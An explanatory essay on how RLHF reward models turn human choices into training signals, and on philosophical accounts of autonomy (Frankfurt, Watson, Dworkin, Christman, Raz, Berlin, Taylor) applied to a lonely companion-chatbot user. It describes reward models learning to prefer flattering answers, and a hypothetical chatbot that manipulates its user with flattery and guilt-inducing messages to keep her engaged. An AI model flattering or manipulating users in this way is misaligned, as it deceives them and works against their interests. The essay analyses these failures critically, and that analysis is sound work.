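# Which human choices count as evidence of preferences when AI systems learn from human feedback

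## How a human choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for tasks such as writing a tactful email or a useful summary, where nobody can write down a formula for success but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. They collect judgments, fit a function called the reward model to predict them, and then train the system to produce output that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for human preferences during the rest of training.

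RLHF is a form of preference learning, a family of methods that use people's choices or ratings to infer how much they want various outcomes. These methods assume that what people choose shows what they prefer, an idea economists call revealed preference. The assumption is often reasonable, but people also choose out of fear or compulsion, after being manipulated, or while using products designed to keep them from leaving. Ordinary training counts these choices the same as any others. Philosophers and economists were debating whether such choices deserve equal weight long before reward models existed.

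*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Most later work cites a demonstration published six years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written rule. People could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data, so even this early system had a modest rule about which responses to ignore.

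### From a comparison to a score

The version that made RLHF standard for chatbots has three steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and trained a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. The contractors preferred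 answers from the resulting system, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT version had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

The second step needs a rule for turning choices into scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two options, A and B, have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is one half. That probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

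Now suppose that 100 people each ask a model what it thinks of their business plan. Each sees a flattering answer A and a frank answer B, and 70 choose A. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make these choices most probable, and they are the scores for which the formula gives 0.7. Solving for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. (Real data are thinner. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected had a single labeler, so a 70/30 pattern would emerge across many similar requests and not from a vote on one.)

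Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, so no score shows that an answer is good in itself. Lambert makes the same point about the labels in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF: the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

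The last step of training can turn a gap of 0.85, which looks like a mild lean towards flattery, into a much stronger one. If the algorithm found the exact optimum of score minus penalty, the model's odds of giving A rather than B would be its original odds multiplied by exp(0.85/w), where w is the weight on the penalty. With w at 1, even odds become 70 to 30. With w at 0.1, they become nearly 5,000 to 1, and the 30 people who wanted frankness have almost no influence on what anyone receives. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, but it pushes in that direction, so a small error about what a choice shows can have a large effect on the finished system.

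### What the rationality parameter can and cannot absorb

The standard way to allow for human error is to multiply the score gap in the formula by a number, usually written β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe β as a measure of how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the one with the higher score. The plain Bradley–Terry formula sets β to 1.

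The value of β affects the size of the estimated gap between the two answers' scores, but no positive value makes B the better answer. In the business-plan case, the choices determine only the product of β and the gap, which is 0.85. The gap is therefore 1.69 if we assume that people choose carelessly (β = 0.5) and 0.42 if we assume that they choose carefully (β = 2). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that changing β has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues add that β cannot be determined from the choices alone, so someone has to calibrate it on cases where the true scores are known.

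That is fine as long as people's errors are random. Suppose 40 of the 100 would choose the flattering answer, A, if they judged purely on the merits. If a tenth of all responses are coin tosses, the allowance Christiano and colleagues built into their system, A's expected share rises from 40 to 41. If nine tenths are coin tosses, it rises to 49. Random error moves the expected result towards an even split but never past it, so with enough people the right answer still comes out ahead.

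Errors that lean one way behave differently. Take the same 100 people, and let the pleasure of praise sway half of the 60 who would otherwise have chosen B. Now 70 choose A. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 cuts the margin of error to a tenth of its size, and the estimate settles more firmly on 70. More data makes the reward model more confident about the wrong ordering. (How one might correct the figure is a matter for the later discussion of excluding, reweighting and modelling choices.)

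In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases are systematic and depend on the situation. They cite the Linda problem, from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Told that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nearly everyone who errs does so in the same direction, so the mistakes do not cancel out.

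Estimating β from the data does not reliably help either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations of people with known biases. For those with an optimism bias, a fitted β did about as well as leaving it at 1, and results got worse as the bias grew. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the problem with a short-sighted person on a grid, who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. A program that models this person as merely noisy infers that the near reward is worth about as much as the far one. In the same study, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. When the program had the right model, irrationality sometimes made the person's preferences easier to infer.

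People can choose without making a mistake and still be answering a slightly different question from the one the standard formula assumes. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car. In one, it speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. A reward model that adds up what happens within each clip scores the first higher, since nothing bad has happened yet. The researchers expected people to prefer the second. When they collected human comparisons in a simpler driving-like grid world, a formula based on the quality of the decisions predicted those comparisons better than the usual sum did.

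*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the noisy-choice model is robust to many kinds of mistaken assumption, while a model of people as perfect choosers is robust to none. These results are good reasons not to require a perfect model of human psychology before training. They are much less reassuring when the error is large, as it is when an influence sways 30 people in 100.

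### Who chooses, and among what

Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can cover many kinds of human behaviour if someone specifies the options the person was choosing among. Switching off a robot, for instance, counts as choosing between what the robot had done so far and what it was about to do. The table interprets the main signals available to developers of language and image models in the same way, though the row on engagement extends the scheme by analogy.

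| Choice | Who makes it | Options it counts as a choice among |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or ranking for pay | Contractors, under a developer's instructions | The answers on the screen |
| Demonstration | Contractors, who write a good answer themselves | Every answer they could have written |
| Comparison during use | Users who see two answers, or several images, and pick one | The answers or images on the screen |
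| Thumbs up or down | Users who take the trouble | Approval or disapproval |
| Engagement: clicks, session length, return visits | Users, usually with no thought of giving feedback | Carrying on or stopping |

When the options are not shown on a screen, the developer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Engagement is the hardest case. A person who keeps scrolling is treated as preferring scrolling to stopping, but this is informative only if they could readily have stopped. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such implicit signals are still attractive because people give them off all the time, while explicit judgments take effort and money. Ouyang and colleagues noted early on that a business building on a language model may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

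Paid comparisons avoid that problem but have others. The InstructGPT researchers told their contractors to work out what the writer of each request had intended, so the contractors were not reporting their own wishes. They were told to put helpfulness to that writer first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people would therefore have made different choices about the same answers depending on the stage. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they trained on reflected the instructions, the fact that this was a paid job, and who was paying. Outsiders can seldom check how much these factors matter in current systems, because developers rarely publish the data. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data together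 with the methods for collecting it. Developers also use other AI models as judges, and it is not public how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people.

### Four things a choice may show

For each of the 70 people who chose the flattering answer about their business plan, the record establishes only that the person picked A, and anything else we conclude about them is an inference.

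A rater who chooses response A may have preferred it. But she may also have chosen it because she mistook its praise for an accurate assessment, in which case she wanted accuracy and didn't get it. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference differ, and that the theory of revealed preference is too limited to connect them. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists this among the objections that RLHF inherited when it borrowed its notion of preference from economics.

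Even if she did prefer the flattering answer, simply because she enjoys praise, it could still be bad for her. If the plan has a flaw, the frank answer might have saved her a good deal of money.

Her choice may also differ from what she would endorse on reflection. If she were told that A was flattery, she might say that she would rather be someone who wants the frank answer. The economist Albert Hirschman drew attention to such preferences about one's own preferences, and Lambert infers from them that preferences may be impossible to measure. Even after long thought, people can endorse something that isn't good for them, such as sacrificing their health for a cause.

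A reward model reduces all this to one number per answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the Bradley–Terry formula does not imply that human values really are a single number, and that a reward model is a proxy, not a measuring device. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning a system with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and say they chose the user's inferred intention for simplicity.

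For many choices, the simplification is harmless. Someone who asks for a two-paragraph summary and picks the answer with two paragraphs over the one with six has probably chosen what she prefers, what is good for her and what she would still endorse tomorrow. With the business plan, all three are in doubt, yet the two choices look the same in the data. Which choices, then, are evidence of what a person prefers, what is good for them, or what they would endorse on reflection?

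## When a choice is a person's own: accounts of autonomy

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through autonomy, the condition in which a person's desires and choices are their own. A person's desires are always their own in the sense that nobody else can have them for that person. But people also act on desires they would gladly be rid of, so an account of autonomy has to explain what makes a desire someone's own in a stronger sense. Philosophers disagree about this, and each account provides a test that a recorded choice could pass or fail.

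Suppose Nora works late shifts in a city where she knows almost nobody. Every night she spends an hour talking to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. She gives each conversation five stars, but during the day she wishes she did not use the chatbot.

The five stars may be honest, since the conversation was pleasant. But her wish is about the habit, so a developer who trusts the rating could still be wrong to conclude that she wants more nights like this one. The problem may also be limited to this habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that people addicted to smoking may be autonomous in general without being autonomous about cigarettes.

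### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential account of when a choice is a person's own in a 1971 essay. Gary Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) with an essay by Watson himself. Frankfurt starts by observing that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. He calls this a second-order volition.

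Frankfurt then imagines three people with the same addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has sided with refraining, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to want it. But Frankfurt concludes that he takes it freely, since he has made the desire his own.

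A record of their purchases would look the same for all three.

On Frankfurt's test, a choice is a person's own if they want the desire behind it to move them. Nora's use of the chatbot fails this test if she wants to act on her desire for sleep but keeps chatting instead. It passes if she only wishes she had friends to talk to and, since she doesn't, is glad that she acts on her desire for company. People say "I wish I didn't use it" in both cases, so even when a user volunteers that sentence, the developer can't tell which case applies.

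Watson objects that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding one to a conflict gives none of the desires special authority. Nora may want her desire for sleep to be the one she acts on, and she may also want to be someone who isn't embarrassed by an unusual friendship. If it takes a third-order desire to settle which of these has authority, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

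Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can stop it by committing decisively to a desire. Someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want that. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson objects that this reply is either arbitrary or self-defeating. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to go to a higher order, it explains nothing. If the commitment itself makes the desire one's own, the levels of desire are unnecessary, because a person can commit directly to a course of action.

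Watson seems right that the levels of desire do not explain what makes a choice a person's own. Still, Frankfurt's reply is useful for interpreting choices, because whether a person has settled a conflict is a fact about them, even if it is not the deepest one. He adds that someone with an unresolved conflict among second-order desires may have no preference about which desire should move them. If that is Nora's situation, interpreting her stars more carefully will not reveal her preference about the habit, because she has not yet formed one.

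### Wanting something and thinking it worthwhile

In his own account, Watson distinguishes wanting a thing from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may suddenly want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that larger considerations outweigh. More commonly, a person values what they want, but wants it more strongly than they value it.

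The difference lies in where a desire comes from, and we cannot tell that from what the person wants. In Watson's example, a person may want to eat because they are hungry, need the nourishment or enjoy meals. Similarly, Nora may open the app because she values the conversation, or to quiet a nagging urge to open it. Watson notes that an urge a person does not value still gives them a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it, taking tranquillisers or having a cold shower. If Nora opens the app to quiet an urge, some of those five stars may reflect relief.

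Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", describe as making up a good and defensible life. A choice passes his test if it follows from what the person judges best by those values, all things considered. This stops the regress differently from Frankfurt's commitment. A person can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep, and someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left.

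If Nora calmly judges that the hour would be better spent asleep, her nightly use fails Watson's test. But the test can also count against her wish. Watson says some aversions come purely from upbringing, as when a person sees no justification for staying married yet recoils from divorce because they learned as a child that it is wicked. Suppose Nora's parents taught her that only pathetic people talk to machines, and on reflection she finds no reason to agree. Her discomfort then does not reflect her values, and she may value the conversations. Frankfurt's test can give the opposite result on the same facts, because he doesn't restrict the basis of a second-order volition and even allows it to be capricious. A developer who let a user's stated wish override her behaviour would be following Frankfurt without having considered Watson's point that the wish may not reflect her values.

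Watson also describes desires that alter a person's judgment for as long as they last. At eleven at night, Nora may sincerely believe that an hour with the chatbot is the best use of her time, though she does not believe it at six in the evening or at breakfast. He compares this to being under the influence of alcohol. Her rating comes at the end of that hour, so on Watson's account the rating is itself doubtful, and not just the visit. (Later parts of the discussion take up ways of collecting judgments at better moments.)

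An economist might object that Nora only says she values sleep, since she never chooses it. Watson partly agrees. He holds that valuing something is partly being disposed to try to get it, so if a supposed value never moved a person in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being theirs. He also admits that wanting and valuing are hard to distinguish by behaviour. But a value can affect what a person does without always determining it. If Nora has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it both times, she has shown a disposition to stop using it, and the economist can no longer say that she only talks about valuing sleep.

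The test has two limits. First, as Watson acknowledges, it does not distinguish compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. Nora acts against her values whether she is unable to close the app or is able to but too tired to make the effort. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to blame her, but less to a developer who only wants to know whether her use reflects her values. The second, more serious limit is that other people can also shape what seems worthwhile to a person in a calm moment.

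### When someone else produced the approval

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises the case of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions its citizens from infancy to love their place in society. These citizens could have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Watson acknowledges in a note that his own account has the same problem, since they could also have the right values.

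Alfred Mele gave the best-known version of this objection in a 1995 book. In his example, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who arrived at her priorities on her own. Beth, her equally talented colleague, cares about many things besides work. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Ann's values to Beth. Afterward, Beth wants to work all day, approves of wanting to, and finds on calm reflection that nothing matters more. Since their values now match, either both women are autonomous or neither is under any test based only on a person's present attitudes. Yet most people feel that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's is not, at least not yet.

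The objection applies to Nora even without brainwashers. Suppose the chatbot tells her every night for six weeks that their friendship is the best thing in her life and that people who disapprove are jealous. Her wish to stop fades, and she becomes a willing user. She still gives five stars every night, but she now passes Frankfurt's test, which she failed before.

Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He considers an addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He also sees nothing incoherent in an outside agency being responsible for a person's having free will. This is defensible as a view about responsibility, since a person with Beth's values may well have to answer for what she does with them. But developers use choices as evidence, and if the product produced Nora's approval,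 her approval is a poor independent check on whether the product gives her what she wants. A later section considers systems that both influence choices and learn from them.

One response is to count a person's approval of a desire or choice only if they give it after considering the desire or choice and how it arose. This kind of approval is called reflective endorsement. In *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, Brixel (2023) describes how widely theories based on it differ. Some require a person to approve of the desire itself, some of its history, and others of the situation that gave rise to it. Many require only that the person would approve if they were informed and at least minimally rational. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural theories such as Frankfurt's, which examine how a person's attitudes fit together now, from procedural theories, which also place conditions on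 how those attitudes came about.

Gerald Dworkin's theory is the best-known procedural theory. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that the process of identification meets certain constraints. In a later formulation, quoted in *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), he calls these constraints procedural independence and requires that nothing has influenced the process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement rules out internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, as well as manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

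Nora currently fails Dworkin's test because she does not identify with her desire for the chatbot. Procedural independence would matter only if she came to approve of that desire. Her approval would count if she had read a thoughtful defence of such friendships and agreed with it, but not if flattery and pressure had worn her down.

The list of bad influences is hard to apply because it includes the word "unacceptable". All children undergo social conditioning, and one seems to need a prior idea of autonomy to say which kinds are unacceptable. According to the encyclopedia entry, defenders of the theory must spell out the conditions. Vice argues that some cases satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still fall short of autonomy. Dworkin's answer is to separate influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect, such as hypnosis, from those that improve it, such as learning to argue.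 This distinction handles clear cases, and a developer can at least look at whether an influence left people more or less able to question it.

### Would she have resisted if she had seen it happening?

John Christman tried to say more precisely which histories are acceptable. In 1991 he set out three conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Second, factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain this lack of resistance. Third, the person's reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

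We can apply this to Nora by imagining that she could have watched her habit form over its first month. She would have seen that she was lonely, that the chatbot was kind, and that she began to look forward to eleven o'clock. She might well have let that happen. But if the app had also identified which messages made her feel guilty about staying away, and sent more of them, she would probably have resisted had she noticed. The hour at the screen and the five stars could be identical in both versions.

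This test correctly implies that Beth's desire is not her own, because she would have resisted the brainwashers had she known about them. If they had numbed her first so that she wouldn't resist, the condition about self-reflection would still rule the desire out. The test has to consider whether she would have resisted while the desire was forming, because after the treatment she might be grateful to the dean.

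Mele points out in his notes that Christman's rationality condition, as stated, covers only reflection on how a desire developed. If Nora took up the chatbot sensibly but became unable to put it down a year later, she would still pass a test that considers only origins. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well, which Mele called "a step in a promising direction". *Beyond History*, an article on what such theories leave out, reports Mele's wider argument that full autonomy also covers whether a person keeps a desire and how far it influences their behaviour.

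Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes two further problems. The first is that whether someone would have resisted is a hypothetical question, and irrelevant accidents could change the answer. Nora might have resisted only after a good night's sleep. The second is that people can dislike how they came to do something they now love. Christman's example is a person who loves playing the piano but hates their crotchety teacher's methods. Nora might likewise resent the advertisement that led her to the app but be glad of the conversations.

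He postponed a full answer. His later work emphasizes whether the person feels alienated from the desire in light of its history, an approach that Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*. The pianist would pass, since she does not feel alienated from her playing. It is also easier to find out whether Nora feels alienated than whether she would have resisted in an imaginary past, because someone can explain the history to her and ask. But Beth might pass too, since she might feel no alienation at all if the brainwashers were thorough. As late as 2025, Mele wrote that far-fetched scenarios had made him cautious about stating what history responsible action requires.

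### Every desire has causes

A sceptic may say that Nora is no different from anybody else. She did not choose to be sociable, to speak English or to find kindness attractive, and everyone's desires ultimately depend on things they had no say in. If unchosen causes disqualify a choice, then no choice in any dataset counts as evidence of a person's preferences.

The usual reply is that freedom from all such causes would not be worth having. Jennings (1996) describes two versions of this reply in *The concept of autonomy*. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines two people on a beach who hear a child in trouble in the water. Both see that they should help, and both do, but only one had the power to act against what reason recommended. Wolf asks why anyone would want that power. Daniel Dennett dislikes the thought that advertisers' tricks control which can of soup he buys at the supermarket, but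 he does not wish that nothing controlled his choice. He is content for quality, price and availability to determine it.

Dennett's example suggests distinguishing choices by what causes them. When a rater picks an answer because it is accurate, the accuracy causes her choice in a way she has no reason to mind, and the choice is informative because of that cause. The developer learns less about an answer's merits from a choice that depends on something irrelevant to them. Watson makes the related point that a kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because the desire to steal operates independently of the thief's own judgments, which would be true even if the desire arose at random, without a cause.

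This answers the sceptic but does not draw a sharp line. A companion chatbot's warmth is a large part of what it offers, and it is also the obvious way to keep someone from leaving. In the same conversation, Nora could value the warmth and also stay longer because of its pull on her.

### Options and other people

The tests so far depend heavily on what a person thinks and feels, or would think and feel, about their own motives. Brixel argues that this gets the explanation backwards. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint may resent acting from such a motive, but she resents it because she is unfree, not the other way around. Brixel's test case is a Stoic slave, modelled on the teachings of Epictetus, who feels no aversion to threats and orders and calmly holds his master's chamber pot. If autonomy depended on his attitudes, he would count as autonomous even though he is a slave.

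Brixel proposes instead that people act autonomously only when they do something for its own sake, and not merely as a means. Applied to preference data, this standard would exclude comparisons by contractors who work purely for their wages, including most of those behind InstructGPT. Yet a contractor who needs the money and follows the instructions carefully can provide excellent evidence of which answer meets them. Judgments made during work that is not autonomous can still be informative, provided that developers interpret them as judgments about the task. But developers cannot take a contractor's willingness to work for wages as a sign that she enjoys the work.

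The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also looks beyond the person's attitudes. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he sets three conditions for an autonomous life, which Davradou and Wood (2000) list in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. To support the second condition, Raz describes two imaginary people. One has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to survive but can decide only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The other shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night. Both make choices constantly, but Raz holds that neither lives autonomously, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about survival.

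A choice passes a test based on Raz if the person had the ability to make it, acceptable alternatives, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. At eleven at night, Nora's alternatives to the chatbot are an empty flat and a sister who is asleep. If she has no others, her choice fails the test, even if she loves the chatbot and approves of all the time she spends with it. If there is also a late café she likes and a colleague who often invites her along, her choice may meet the requirement for acceptable alternatives but still fail Frankfurt's test.

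The obvious objection is that "adequate" is vague and the condition could disqualify many ordinary choices. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues for a more demanding standard, an optimal set of options. The paper also argues that even adequacy demands more than people usually suppose, and that for some people an adequate set may have to include immoral options. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz is too strict in holding that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good and that bad options don't matter to its value.

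These disputes matter less for training than they may seem to, because a choice from a poor set of options still shows something. Nora prefers the chatbot to an empty flat. The error would be to record this as a preference for the chatbot over company. Jeon and colleagues make the inference from any choice depend on the options the person had, so Raz's condition amounts to a demand that developers get the options right, including those that never appear on a screen. (People may also stop wanting what they cannot have. These adaptive preferences, and Charles Taylor's account of how people misread their own desires, belong to the next section.)

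The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that "relational autonomy" often refers to feminist accounts that reject the picture of people as isolated selves. Some of these accounts are substantive, meaning that they restrict what an autonomous person can believe or value. For example, an essay in the magazine The Philosopher describes feminists who hold that nobody can be autonomous without self-esteem, or without seeing herself as other people's equal. Dworkin would disagree, because on his view a person could autonomously decide to live by someone else's orders.

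The argument for a substantive condition is that oppression can shape the standards people use to reflect on their choices. A woman who learned from childhood that her wishes matter less than her husband's may think hard about deferring to him and endorse it because of what she learned, so her endorsement does not show that the choice is her own. If Nora believes she is too dull for human company, she has chosen the chatbot partly because of that belief, whether or not she would defend the choice.

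But philosophers who share these concerns disagree about such cases. Khader (2020) notes that some feminists see the woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission as proof that a traditional life can be autonomous, while others think she refutes any theory that would allow it. A developer has even less standing to decide. A filter that discarded ratings from people with low self-esteem would silence users whom others already disregard. A defender of the substantive condition could answer that it identifies something wrong with a person's circumstances and does not justify ignoring her. That answer is reasonable, and a developer who accepted it would keep her ratings but be more cautious about what they show.

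### What a log of choices leaves out

Besides five stars a night, Nora's log might include that she deleted the app and came back, which messages brought her back, and what was on her screen at the time. A developer could use these records to argue that something is wrong. But most of the tests require knowing her attitude to her own desire, which the log would not contain. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, draws on Dennett's work to argue that it is hard even to specify what behaviour would count as evidence of a desire about a desire, since competing descriptions of a person's mind can fit the same behaviour. Asking Nora may not settle it either, as Wakeman also cites psychological research indicating that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes.

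The table shows how each test applies to Nora's nightly use of the chatbot. The third column lists only facts that a log of choices cannot contain.

| Account | A choice passes if | Facts needed that no log of choices can contain | Verdict on Nora's nightly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: hierarchy of desires | The person wants the desire behind it to move them | Which desire moved her, and whether she wants it to | Fails if she wants to sleep instead; passes if she only wishes she had friends to talk to |
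| Watson: values | It follows from what the person judges best in a calm, undeceived moment | That judgment, and whether her wish reflects it or only her upbringing | Fails if she judges sleep the better use of the hour; may pass if her wish is a learned distaste |
| Dworkin: procedural independence | The person identifies with the desire, and nothing has subverted their reflection | Whether she identifies with it, and how she came to | Fails now; still fails if flattery wears down her wish |
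| Christman: history, in the 1991 version | The person did not resist the desire as it formed, or would not have if they had paid attention | What she would have done in a situation that never occurred | Probably passes if loneliness and kindness explain the habit; probably fails if guilt-inducing messages do |
| Raz: abilities, options and independence | The person had the ability to choose, acceptable alternatives and freedom from coercion and manipulation | What she could realistically have done away from the screen | Fails if the only alternative is an empty flat |
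| Substantive relational accounts | The person also has, for example, self-esteem and a sense of being others' equal | How she regards herself | Fails if she thinks she is unworthy of human company |

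## Desires produced by fear, compulsion and other internal hindrances

Frankfurt, Watson and Dworkin all assume that a person's own mind can hinder them. Thomas Hobbes would not have called this a loss of freedom. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. A man in chains lacks liberty, but a man too ill to get out of bed lacks only the power to move. Hobbes adds that "Fear and liberty are consistent". A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear the ship will sink, or pays a debt only for fear of prison, does so willingly and could refuse.

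By this definition, a woman who is too frightened of crowds to leave her flat is free to go out as long as nobody has locked the door. Hobbes can still accept that she is stuck by saying that she lacks the power to leave. Whether she lacks freedom or only power matters little to a developer who wants to learn from her choices, because either way her evenings at home may show how frightened she is and very little about whether she likes company. The distinction matters more when other people are deciding what they may do about her.

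### Who speaks for the "true self"?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. Nobody is forcing her to take either turn. But she is addicted to cigarettes and wants to reach the tobacconist before it closes, even though the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She would gladly be rid of the urge. Hobbes would call her free, but many people would say she is not in control of where she is going.

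Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called freedom from interference by other people "negative" liberty, and being one's own master "positive" liberty. He worried that people could use the positive idea to justify coercion. They might divide the driver into two selves, one that wants to keep the appointment and one that wants to smoke, and call the first her "real" self. Someone who claimed to know what her real self wants better than she does could then force her to do it and say that she was only getting her own way. In the worst versions, people identify the real self with a whole church, race or state, whose rulers oppress people while claiming to free them.

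Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of goals they would pursue if better informed, but he objected to denying that this is coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

A developer could make the same mistake on a small scale by deciding that a user's five-star rating came from a craving and changing it to one star, because that is what she "really" thinks. There may be good reasons not to train on the five-star rating, but changing it puts a rating she never gave into the data, and the next person to use the data will take it for hers.

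Berlin admitted that people could misuse negative liberty in the same way, by saying that nobody should interfere with the "real" person inside. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?* goes further, arguing that his worries apply to any concept of liberty and do not count against the positive one in particular. The historian Quentin Skinner points out that someone who objects to internal obstacles is still defining freedom as an absence of obstacles. So someone can agree that a phobia limits a person without believing in a true self.

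### Taylor's argument that we can be wrong about what we want

Charles Taylor argued in a 1979 essay, later reprinted as *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), that people who shared Berlin's fears had retreated to a definition of freedom that was easy to defend but too simple. Askland's *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* reconstructs and criticises his argument.

Taylor distinguishes having options from being able to use them. People are free under an "opportunity-concept" of freedom if enough options are open to them, but under an "exercise-concept" they are free only to the extent that they have effectively shaped their own lives. A man who is paralysed by fear of breaking a rule he absorbed as a child, and does not believe in, has the opportunity but cannot use it.

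Taylor argues that counting obstacles is not enough to measure freedom. A new traffic light stops people many times a day, while a ban on their religion may stop them once a week. The ban still takes away more freedom, because worship matters more to them than driving without stopping. Taylor concedes that a defender of negative liberty can accept this point and add that some options are more significant than others.

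But people also judge the worth of their own desires, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. A man may find that spite keeps damaging a relationship he values, or that a fear of public speaking keeps him out of a career he would love. The spite and the fear are his own feelings, but they obstruct his purposes, and he could lose them, in Taylor's words, "without any loss whatsoever to who I am". RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011), an article on the essay, adds self-deception and lack of self-control to these obstacles, and concludes that removing external obstacles can make freedom more likely but cannot guarantee it.

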